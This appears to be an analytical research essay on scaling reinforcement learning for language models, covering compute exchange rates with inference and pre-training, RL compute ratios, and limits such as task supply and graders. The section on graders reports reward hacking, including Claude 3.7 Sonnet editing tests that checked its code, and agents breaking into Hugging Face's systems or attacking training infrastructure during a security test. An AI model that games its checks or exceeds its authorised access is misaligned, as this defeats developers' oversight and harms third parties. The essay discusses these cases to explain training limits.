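Jacob suggested three reasons RL might yield less information per unit of compute as training goes on. First, scores become more predictable as the model improves, although pre-training has a similar problem and harder tasks help in both cases. Second, the model may overfit, learning quirks of its training tasks more than anything a benchmark would measure. Third, attempts get longer but each still ends in a single score, which he thought counted clearly against RL.

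Ord worked out the effect of length using DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Its average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps, or roughly one token per step. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps n, the compute for the whole run grows as

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n ≈ n² / 2

so 100 times the compute pays for only 10 times the steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, then

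score = s × log n = (s / 2) × log C + constant

and the slope against compute is half what it would have been with attempts of fixed length. Jacob generalised the result. If length grows as n to the power k, compute grows as n to the power k + 1, and the slope is divided by k + 1.

The factor of two is an upper limit for R1-Zero, because its responses did not start from zero length. With the figures above, going from step 800 to step 8,000 takes about 51 times the tokens instead of 100, which would divide the slope by 1.7. Cheng and colleagues' runs show a similar effect, with one model's slope about 1.4 times as steep against training steps as against GPU-hours. The growth in response length during training can therefore explain much of the difference between the RL and inference slopes, and perhaps all of it in some runs.

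They can't account for the whole million. In Ord's calculation, RL needs three tenfold steps to match one tenfold step of pre-training. The three is the product of a factor of 2 from the o1 charts and a factor of 1.5 from the older studies of training and inference. If RL needs e tenfold steps for each one of pre-training, then matching a k-fold increase in pre-training takes a k^e-fold increase in RL. Jacob guessed that e is between 1.5 and 2, and could be closer to 1 in some kinds of training, such as runs with a fixed attempt length.

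| Exponent e | RL increase that matches 100 times more pre-training | Pre-training increase that 100 times more RL matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 22 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 4.6 |

Nobody has measured the exponent for a leading model. The last column is more useful to a developer deciding about the next hundredfold increase, and the disagreement there is much smaller. Even at Ord's exponent, 100 times more RL helps more than quadrupling pre-training compute.

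Developers could keep the slope high by limiting the length of attempts, but Jacob noted that they have less reason to do so while good tasks are scarcer than compute. A limit would also lower the ceiling, judging by the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, in which longer attempts raised it. Overfitting is more straightforward to address, by training on more and better tasks. Jacob expected developers to spend more on tasks as RL compute became expensive, which would move the slope towards that of pre-training.

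### Raising the limit on longer thinking

An exchange rate between RL and inference only makes sense where either could produce the gain. Another participant argued that often only RL can, because a model's score levels off as it thinks for longer, and more RL raises the level it reaches. As an example, he supposed that xAI had increased its RL compute about 10,000-fold for Grok 4. By Ord's rule, an early version without that RL should match the finished model if it thinks for 100 times as long, but he doubted that it would.

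Epoch AI similarly argues that RL has enabled models to complete tasks that earlier ones could not manage with any amount of inference compute, so the exchange rate is undefined for those tasks. They include many of the tasks that METR, a research organisation, uses to measure how long a task AI systems can carry out. On tasks that a model can already solve by thinking for longer, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra inference often seems more efficient. It adds that his figures may understate the returns to inference, since they mostly leave out methods such as generating many answers and picking the best.

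Ord accepted that RL makes longer reasoning productive, and said that most of RL's benefit comes from this. But he replied that a developer pays for RL only once, while paying for the longer reasoning with every answer. If the next gain requires ten times as many tokens, serving each customer costs ten times as much, and having more customers doesn't reduce the cost per customer.

The participant answered that this meant progress would continue but become more expensive, which he found reasonable and much less surprising than a slowdown. He expected the next three tenfold increases in RL to help at least as much as the last three, because each would make still longer reasoning worthwhile. Ord still thought progress would slow, but called this secondary to his main claim that growth in compute will help less than it used to. He also conceded that his line about RL "nearing its effective limit"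 had come across more strongly than he intended.

How much the recurring cost matters depends on why it rises. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons. A model may use more compute because it is completing a larger task, which would also cost more to give to a person. Or it may use more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Suppose a model does a job that would cost $100 to give to a person for $5, and its successor does an $800 job for $40. The bill is eight times larger, but the customer still pays 5% of the human price. If the successor needed $40 for the original $100 job, the customer would pay 40% of the human price.

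Ord's comparison of the two Claude models belongs to the second kind, because the benchmark questions stayed the same while the number of tokens rose by as much as thirtyfold. That supports his worry about the first reasoning models. The worry applies less clearly to the long software tasks that developers now train for, where much of the extra compute goes into work that would also take a person many hours. The price of completing any fixed task has also been falling, so a cost that looks prohibitive when a model comes out may not stay that way.

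### Thinking for longer than in training

How long a model can usefully think may depend on how long its attempts were during RL. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that benefit from more inference compute only up to the amount they used per task in training from models that continue to benefit beyond it, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation. If the longest attempts in training were 100,000 tokens, only a model with this ability would gain from extending its thinking from 100,000 tokens to a million.

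The longest attempt in training would make a poor boundary, because one freak attempt could move it a long way. Tillman therefore sets the boundary at an amount N such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. He describes what happens past N with two quantities. One is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. The other is a slope p, which compares the actual gain past N with the gain that the earlier trend would have predicted:

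score at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

where f is the curve fitted to results below N, and C is now the compute used on one task. Suppose that a model scores 40% at N and has been gaining 20 points per tenfold step. At ten times N, it scores 40% if p is 0, 50% if p is 0.5, and 60% if p is 1.

Tillman believes that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were models of the first kind. He thinks developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his November 2026 essay, and perhaps only in some subjects. He expects it to come more easily in fields such as mathematics and computer security, where a model can check its progress. He also expects it to improve as models get better at managing long contexts and dividing work among several agents. Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this, because developers don't publish how much compute their training tasks used.

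If he is right, Ord's exchange rate held only for the lengths that the models behind it had seen in training. Within that range, 3 times more inference could replace 10 times more RL. Beyond that range, more inference could not replace any RL, and further progress required more RL with longer attempts. Ord's rule would then overstate how well inference could substitute for RL.

For a model that extrapolates, the rate depends on p. With the slopes from the o1 charts, a tenfold increase in inference adds 30 points below N and 30 × p points beyond it, while a tenfold increase in RL adds about 15. At p = 1, Ord's rate continues unchanged past N. At p = 0.5, tenfold increases in inference and RL add about the same, and below 0.5 RL adds more. These numbers are only an illustration, since a real score can't keep rising by 30 points, and Tillman expects p to fall as compute goes further past N.

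Compute extrapolation could also make RL cheaper. If a model trained on 100,000-token attempts can use a million tokens productively, the developer doesn't have to train it on million-token attempts. Attempts can then grow more slowly during training, which removes part of the cause of RL's shallow slope. But customers would have more reason to buy very long reasoning, so more of the total cost would be incurred each time the model is used, as Ord predicted.

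A test can easily hide the difference between the two kinds of model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that an apparent plateau may come from the test's limit on time or turns. It also notes that few studies cover a wide range of inference compute. An evaluator who stops a model after an hour could conclude that it has reached its limit when it would have kept improving for a day.

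### Pre-training starts to improve again

Ord compared RL with pre-training when he believed that the growth of pre-training had stalled. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published new evidence on this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports the log-perplexity, another name for the pre-training loss, of OpenAI's pre-trained models on a fixed set of held-out text from the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since gone below 0.8.

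Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe a fit in which pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pre-training has not plateaued. But the data mostly support Ord for the period he was writing about. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter commentary, points out that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. On this measure, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

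The flat stretch may be partly a measurement artefact. The commentary mentions that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The new vocabulary is about twice as large, so a token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart would understate how much GPT-4o improved. Ord himself has raised the concern that the curve's shape comes from the measurement. The commentary expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

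If the flat stretch is real, it strengthens one part of Ord's argument. His comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 all fall within that stretch, so better pre-training probably explains little of the threefold saving in tokens from one model to the next. Other changes, such as better training methods and tasks, could still explain some of the saving. The same comparison would be much less informative for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.3, because their pre-training and RL have been improving together.

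Better data and methods can lower loss too, so the recent decline doesn't show how much pre-training compute OpenAI added, and it can't settle whether the exponent is 1.5 or 3. But it undermines a forecast that assumes pre-training is finished and all further progress will come from RL. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, better pre-training also made the RL that followed more productive.

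Pachocki describes the other methods used to build AI systems as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from pre-training. He reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. But many things improved at the same time, so the drop in loss may not have caused the results, according to the commentary. Separating the effect of pre-training from the other improvements would require applying the same RL to several models pre-trained with known amounts of compute, then comparing their scores at equal thinking length. No leading developer has published such a comparison.

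## Room to grow by reallocating existing compute

A developer can increase RL compute without new chips by moving compute from other uses. Early growth in RL required little of this, because RL was such a small part of training that multiplying it by ten barely changed the total. The remaining room for growth depends on how large RL already is relative to the rest of the leading developers' training, which they rarely publish. It also depends on how much compute they can move out of experiments or rent from other users of AI chips.

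### What a tenfold step adds to the total

Let pre-training take 1 unit of compute and RL take r units, so that r is the RL ratio and the final training run takes 1 + r. If the developer multiplies RL by ten and leaves pre-training alone, the total grows by a factor of

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL ratio before the step | Growth in total compute for 10 times more RL | Largest possible growth in RL if the total stays fixed |
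|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09× | 101× |
| 0.1 | 1.8× | 11× |
| 1 | 5.5× | 2× |
| 10 | 9.2× | 1.1× |

The last column gives the upper limit, where the developer gives up pre-training altogether, which nobody would do. Going from a ratio of 0.01 to a ratio of 1 multiplies RL compute by a hundred but only doubles the total. The next hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about 50. If returns are logarithmic, both increases improve performance by the same amount.

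The formula assumes that the developer keeps the same pre-trained model. If pre-training compute grows in proportion to RL compute, using ten times as much RL compute requires ten times as much total compute, whatever the ratio between the two.

The ratio of RL to pre-training is lower in FLOP than in money, because RL uses chips less fully. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed. For RL they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At the midpoints of the main-text ranges, a FLOP of RL costs twice as much as a FLOP of pre-training. A developer would then spend equal amounts on the two stages at a FLOP ratio of only 0.5, so the period of cheap growth ends sooner when measured in money.

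### How much RL the known models received

DeepSeek's models are the best documented, yet the two published estimates of their ratio of RL to pre-training compute differ fivefold. Epoch AI's figure of 20% for R1 comes from Ege Erdil, who estimated that RL used 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generated about 2 trillion tokens. Pre-training the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Khatri and colleagues base their figure of 3.75% for R1-Zero on 100,000 GPU-hours of RL. This implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pre-training, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025).

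DeepSeek's own training details imply far fewer tokens than Erdil's figure. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts in total. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developer capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 tokens after that. Even if every attempt had reached the cap, the model would have written only about 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of Erdil's figure. But the average length rose only from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over the first 8,000 steps, so those steps produced about 0.02 trillion tokens.

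Erdil's numbers imply 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At that rate, R1-Zero's upper limit of 0.21 trillion tokens comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of pre-training compute. The figure in GPU-hours is higher, at 3.75%, because RL left the chips idle more of the time. Epoch AI estimates that V3's pre-training ran at about 23% of peak speed, and R1-Zero's RL could have reached at most about half that.

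R1 had its own RL stages, but DeepSeek lists only about 80 hours on 512 H800 chips for R1, compared with 198 hours for R1-Zero. Even running at full 8-bit speed without a pause, those chips would have performed about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 80 hours, half of Erdil's estimate. The 20% figure is therefore too high, probably by a factor of ten or more. If the real ratio was 2% or less, DeepSeek had room in early 2025 for nearly two tenfold increases in RL compute by reallocating existing compute, instead of less than one.

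Some other reasoning models received even less RL. Nvidia used 140,000 GPU-hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to about 10^23 FLOP, or less than 1% of the compute Meta used to pre-train the original base model. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with RL for only 90 steps of 512 attempts each, which took less than 0.01% of the compute used for pre-training. Both models scored well on benchmarks, but Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained them to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. A good score is therefore poor evidence of how much RL a model received. These low ratios are also weak evidence about o1 and o3, which were at the frontier and had no stronger reasoning model to copy.

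The leading American laboratories have been more willing to publicise how much their RL compute has grown than how it compares with pre-training compute. OpenAI's launch chart for o3 shows a tenfold increase in compute over o1, which was released four months earlier. Epoch AI interprets the chart's axis as RL compute, because a model trained with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute would be unlikely to score 25% on a hard mathematics competition. Khatri and colleagues cite xAI for a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Some forecasters infer that Grok 4 used nearly as much compute for RL as for pre-training, but a tenfold increase can't establish that unless Grok 3's RL compute is also known.

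Laboratories seem to have spent little on RL at first. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI estimates that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy about 10^26 FLOP, roughly the compute used in the largest training runs at the time. After o3 appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis still described the laboratories' spending on RL as small compared with their spending on pre-training.

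The clearest report of a ratio around 1 comes from a smaller company, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In February 2026, its *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced a model trained with 20 times more RL than its predecessor, on the same pre-trained base. Post-training the new model took more compute than pre-training the base. Post-training can include steps other than RL, so the ratio of RL to pre-training compute may have been a little lower. If it was about 1, the predecessor's was about 0.05, and the twentyfold increase in RL raised total training compute by a factor of only 1.9.

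Three months later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported that 85% of the new model's compute went to additional training and RL on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. That is 5.7 times the compute used to train the base model. An unknown part of it was further pre-training, so 5.7 is an upper limit on the ratio of RL compute to base model compute.

These ratios are a poor guide to OpenAI or Anthropic. Moonshot had already paid to pre-train Kimi K2.5, so Cursor paid almost entirely for later training, and ten times more RL would have cost it almost ten times as much. A high ratio can also involve only a modest amount of compute. If a base model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as DeepSeek-V3 did, a ratio of 5.7 would mean 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of RL, well below the largest pre-training runs. Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI,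 using ten times more total compute, and the two companies have to pay for its pre-training too.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had the largest recent training run with a published size. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI called the run its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. At 30% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a month, and newer chips perform more. But the number of chips doesn't determine the RL ratio, because OpenAI could have divided their time between pre-training and RL in any proportion.

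### When RL was due to catch up

In May 2025, Epoch AI's Josh You forecast that RL compute would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026, assuming that the largest RL runs were somewhere near R1's in scale and would grow tenfold every three to five months. After that, RL compute would grow with total training compute, at about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

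His starting point of 6 × 10^23 FLOP now looks too high, but a lower one would only slightly delay the date when RL catches up with the largest training runs. If those runs used 10^26 FLOP and grew fourfold a year, while RL compute grew tenfold every four months, RL would catch up in about 11 months starting from Epoch AI's figure and about 16 months starting from one ten times lower.

The assumed pace matters far more. If RL compute had grown tenfold a year, catching up would have taken more than five years from either start. The evidence for the pace that You assumed was a single pair of models, and a developer's first scale-up of a new method may well be its fastest. Composer 1.5 reached parity with its base within the forecast period. This makes the forecast more credible but does not confirm it for the laboratories You had in mind.

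### Whether RL should outgrow pre-training

A developer at a ratio of 1 could still move compute from pre-training to RL. Whether it should depends on what each stage contributes. In the simplest model, both have logarithmic returns:

performance = a × log P + b × log R

P is pre-training compute, R is RL compute, and a and b are the respective slopes of performance against the logarithm of compute. The split is best when an extra unit of compute adds as much performance in either stage, so a/P = b/R. The best ratio R/P is therefore b/a, whatever the total budget. If RL needs e tenfold increases in compute to match the gain from one tenfold increase in pre-training compute, the best ratio is 1/e. Ord's exponent of 3 gives a ratio of 0.33, and Jacob's guess of 1.5 to 2 gives 0.5 to 0.67. A developer that uses equal compute for both stages would already be using more for RL than is optimal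 under this model.

With other curves, the best ratio changes as the budget grows. Suppose that each stage closes part of the remaining gap to perfect performance according to a power law:

gap = A / P^α + B / R^β

Here A, B, α and β are positive constants. The best amount of RL compute grows as P^((1 + α)/(1 + β)). With the invented values α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute doubles the best ratio of RL to pre-training compute, because pre-training reaches diminishing returns sooner. Swapping the two exponents roughly halves the ratio. Nobody has published these exponents for a leading model.

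The two stages also affect each other, which neither formula accounts for. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best RL share rose with the budget, because RL achieved little until the model was strong enough to learn from its own attempts. Similarly, Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering a commercial coding model's pre-training loss improved its performance after RL. Moving too much compute from pre-training to RL will therefore make the RL less effective.

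Heavy use of RL can also change which model is worth pre-training. The Chinchilla rule, widely used for pre-training alone, recommends about 20 tokens of text per parameter. But each rollout token takes more compute in a larger model, so a developer planning a great deal of RL may prefer a smaller model trained on more text. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope of the chip company MatX discussed the possibility that RL has pushed models 100 times past the Chinchilla point. Such a model is inefficient to pre-train, but the developer recovers the extra compute when generating rollouts and serving users.

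RL can also teach skills that are hard to learn from any amount of pre-training, because existing text seldom records what the model needs to practise. Composer 1.5, for instance, sometimes runs out of context (the limited amount of text it can take into account at once) before it has finished a task. It then summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Human text contains few examples of a program summarising its own unfinished work. A developer could write some by hand, but would have to guess which details the model will need later. In RL, the model practises with its own summaries, and the grader rewards the attempts that go on to succeed.

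A developer could thus have good reason to spend more compute on RL than the simple model recommends. Suppose that 20 separate skills each need RL equal to 5% of pre-training compute. Together they bring the ratio of RL to pre-training compute to 1, even if pre-training can teach everything else with far less compute than RL. Another 20 skills would bring the ratio to 2. Adding skills widens what the model can do, and each new skill starts on the steep early part of its own curve, but this doesn't reduce the compute needed for the next tenfold step on an old skill.

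### Compute now spent on experiments

The final training run accounts for only a small part of a developer's research spending. The rest pays for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and models the developer never releases. Denain and Wu compared three companies. They used their organisation's earlier estimate for OpenAI, and the figures that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

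| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Growth if final runs took everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4× |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4× |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1× |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted them to dollars using assumed chip prices and utilisation. These estimates have wide margins of error. The video model Hailuo 02 makes up about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. OpenAI's figure is for 2024, before most of the growth in RL, and the company may have already reallocated some of this compute since then.

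A developer could not reach the last column of the table, because without experiments it would not know what to run. Khatri and colleagues used only a quarter of their 400,000 GPU-hours on their longest run. From the shorter trials, they learned which update rule to use and how much the model's ceiling would rise with a fix for rounding errors that MiniMax had already published. A company that follows the leaders might need fewer trials, since it can copy methods that others have tested. MiniMax's larger share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not.

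A partial shift is more plausible. A developer with an RL ratio of 1 that spends 10% of its research compute on final runs could triple its RL compute by raising that share to 20% and giving all of the increase to RL. At a share of 40%, RL compute would be seven times its original level, and the budget for experiments would be a third smaller. Doubling the share again would leave only a fifth of research compute for experiments, and the share could not double after that. The developer would also have to maintain the larger share every year to keep its runs at the new size.

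### Compute now used by others

Leading developers can also take over a larger share of the world's AI chips. Analysts compare fleets of different chips in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines as each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. OpenAI had roughly 10–15% of those running, including what it used for research, training and serving customers.

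Anthropic probably had at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The five leading developers, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute. The estimates for Google and Meta are the weakest, because both companies also use their chips for things like recommending content and advertisements, and Google rents many out to cloud customers. Smaller language-model developers and makers of image, video and biology models use some of the rest.

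If the five companies together use a little under half of the world's AI compute, taking over the rest would slightly more than double their compute. A single company has more room to grow. OpenAI could in theory grow seven- to tenfold by renting every AI chip in the world, but its rivals want the same chips. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. It will pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of Colossus 2. The deal increases Anthropic's share without changing the five companies' total. Epoch AI also notes that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, so taking chips from other users is becoming more expensive.

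The leading companies have steadily taken a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and keep up these rates would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Their growing share would multiply their compute by about four over that period, or by about a third more each year than growth in the world's supply alone. Once they hold most of the world's compute, theirs can grow only as fast as the total supply.

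Suppose a developer that spends equal compute on RL and pre-training doubles both its share of the world's chips and the share of its research compute that goes to final runs. Its final run becomes four times as large. If pre-training stays the same size and RL gets all of the increase, RL compute grows sevenfold, which is less than one order of magnitude.

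## Limits other than compute: tasks, graders, elapsed time and safety holds

More chips do little to relax several other limits on scaling RL. A larger run needs tasks of the right difficulty, graders that the model can't fool, and enough days for the attempts to finish. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their RL while they repaired their safeguards.

### When scores stop carrying information

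In DeepSeek's method, a group of 16 attempts is wasted if all succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

p^16 + (1 − p)^16

| Success rate on the task | Wasted groups | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 16 |
| 90% | 19% | 20 |
| 99% | 85% | 108 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 1,000 |

The figures are the same for failures, so a task that the model solves 1% of the time also wastes 85% of its groups. As the model masters a fixed set of tasks, it needs more and more attempts to get one useful comparison, which is one reason the fitted curves flatten towards a ceiling.

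Training software can skip tasks that the model has mastered, but other tasks then have to replace them. It can allow more attempts at tasks that are too hard, which *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes as the usual practice. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, 256 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success, but they use 16 times as much compute as 16 attempts.

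Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for one stage of RL, but *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) points out that the team had to be very selective. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach. Finding such questions requires running the model on many candidates and rejecting most of them, and the search has to be repeated when the model improves.

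### The supply and price of tasks

Software is the easiest field in which to collect tasks because programmers have left behind millions of solved problems, many with tests attached. Kourabi and Patel describe how the SWE-rebench project started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 public projects and kept those that fixed a described problem and included tests. A language model then wrote installation instructions for each one, and software ran the tests before and after the change. A task qualified only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original pull requests. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on a similar number, 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

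A run with as many attempts as R1-Zero's, about 5.3 million, would try each of those 24,667 tasks about 215 times. If the developer used ten times as much compute to make more attempts of the same length, the run would try each task about 2,150 times, and the model would have mastered many of them long before then. The developer could instead keep the number of tasks the same and make each attempt ten times longer, but it would then need tasks that justify the extra length, which are harder to find.

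Suppliers usually have to build tasks outside programming from scratch. For training models to operate websites, they hire programmers to copy the interfaces of services such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. Kourabi and Patel put the price at about $20,000 per site and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Even 500 sites would cost $10 million, or 0.2% of the $5 billion that Denain and Wu attribute to OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The AI company can also reuse each site for later models.

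Expert labour is harder to scale. Doctors, lawyers and accountants design tasks in their own fields, write model solutions and decide how to score the results, typically on contracts of three months or more. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge, a large supplier of such experts, had annual revenue of close to $1 billion. They also counted more than 35 companies that sell environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Anthropic buys from more than a dozen, perhaps to make environments a cheap commodity. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and is building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins.

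Demand has grown quickly. The head of product for RL environments at Scale AI, another supplier, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, puts the laboratories' spending on environments in the billions of dollars. (He is the podcaster, and Kourabi's co-author is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.)

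A shortage of tasks may already hold some developers back. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Qwen spends only about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training, and they expect Chinese suppliers of environments to speed up RL in China if there is enough compute. But a low ratio can have causes other than a lack of material for tasks. They put the ratio for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro under 5%, although Google has plenty of chips and owns Gmail, Docs and Maps, which other laboratories have to imitate. They think internal politics has delayed Google's use of these products for RL.

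Models can already write some of their own tasks. In the SWE-smith project, a language model installs a working program and introduces faults into it, for example by making subtle errors in a function or undoing a past repair. The program's existing tests confirm each fault and later grade attempted repairs. Since breaking a program is easier than repairing it, a model can produce tasks that it can't yet solve reliably. These faults may be less realistic than programmers' own, so Kourabi and Patel expect laboratories to use real pull requests for realism and artificial faults for volume.

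This works because the tests already exist. In law or medicine, the model would also have to write the grading criteria, and it could leave out the things it doesn't understand. At least one company is trying to have models write them, but in January 2026 the laboratories still mostly used criteria written by people.

### Graders that the model can fool

Developers began with mathematics and code because a short program can check the answer. For work without a single right answer, they have a second language model score each attempt against a rubric, a written list of criteria. OpenAI trained its Deep Research product partly this way, according to Patel and Kourabi. It also recruited more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for medical answers. These rubrics are used to test models and could also be used to train them.

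A developer that moves to harder tasks to escape the ceiling also needs more accurate graders. Suppose a grader accepts every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones. When the model succeeds half the time, 98% of the rewarded attempts are correct. When it succeeds 1% of the time, only about a third are correct, and RL mostly reinforces errors.

The grader's mistakes also stop being random once the model learns to cause them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Patel and Kourabi mention a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests meant to check its code.

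Longer runs are more likely to find such loopholes. If a loophole turns up by chance once in a million attempts, a run of 50,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of finding it, while a run of R1-Zero's size would find it about five times. The training formula then rewards cheating most strongly on tasks that are too hard for the model. When one attempt succeeds by cheating and the other 15 fail, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1.73 for each correct attempt when four out of 16 succeed.

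The problem persisted in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the trials, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none.

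Developers can evidently reduce the behaviour. Anthropic had also made it much rarer between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 by repairing environments and clarifying what they rewarded. But this takes skilled work on each environment, so more environments need more work, and a stronger model can find loopholes that its predecessor missed. OpenAI's result comes from one kind of task, and its own staff designed the trial.

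### Work that can't be graded or repeated

Training on gradable tasks improves some other abilities but not all of them, so developers still need to grade other kinds of work. Patel and Kourabi mention that o3 could work out where a photograph was taken without explicit training for it, and that OpenAI found strong generalisation to unfamiliar situations when it trained models to follow safety rules. Scale AI's product head also sees some generalisation, but told Kantrowitz that it has "fundamental limitations". Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training raised one model's planning score and lowered another's.

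On GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, graders rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human expert's about 71% of the time. This doesn't show that skills transfer between fields, because laboratories buy training tasks in many of the fields tested. Kourabi and Patel attribute the improved spreadsheet and slide skills that some companies advertise to direct training on such work. If that is typical, each new field needs its own environments, and the supply of tasks matters much more than it would if skills transferred.

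Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must be repeatable as well as gradable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and compare what they do. It is also easy to check whether an order on Amazon's website went through, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. He thinks this is an underrated reason why models have improved more slowly at operating computers than at coding. He also names other causes, such as the scarcity of good visual material in pre-training.

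Repetition matters so much because each attempt's score is compared with the average for its group. In a group of one, that average is the attempt's own score, so its advantage is always zero. An older algorithm, PPO, avoids this by training a second model, the critic, to predict the score. The model being trained can then learn from a single attempt, but the critic needs many similar cases before it predicts well.

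Some evidence suggests that computer use is a poor example of a lasting barrier. *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), an unsigned news digest, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use test, close to its 82.7% on a test of command-line work. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, however. OSWorld also runs on virtual machines that a developer can copy and reset, so the result shows that models can learn computer use where someone has made it repeatable, which is consistent with the argument.

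OpenAI has since extended this approach to much of the web. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company built an "offline world" of stored web material for its agents to use in training, and considers live access unnecessary. Stored pages suit tasks that involve searching and reading, because they are the same for every attempt. Tasks such as placing an order still need a working copy of the site that responds to the agent. Dwarkesh Patel himself expects rapid progress once models can build these copies, which would also give them good practice at coding.

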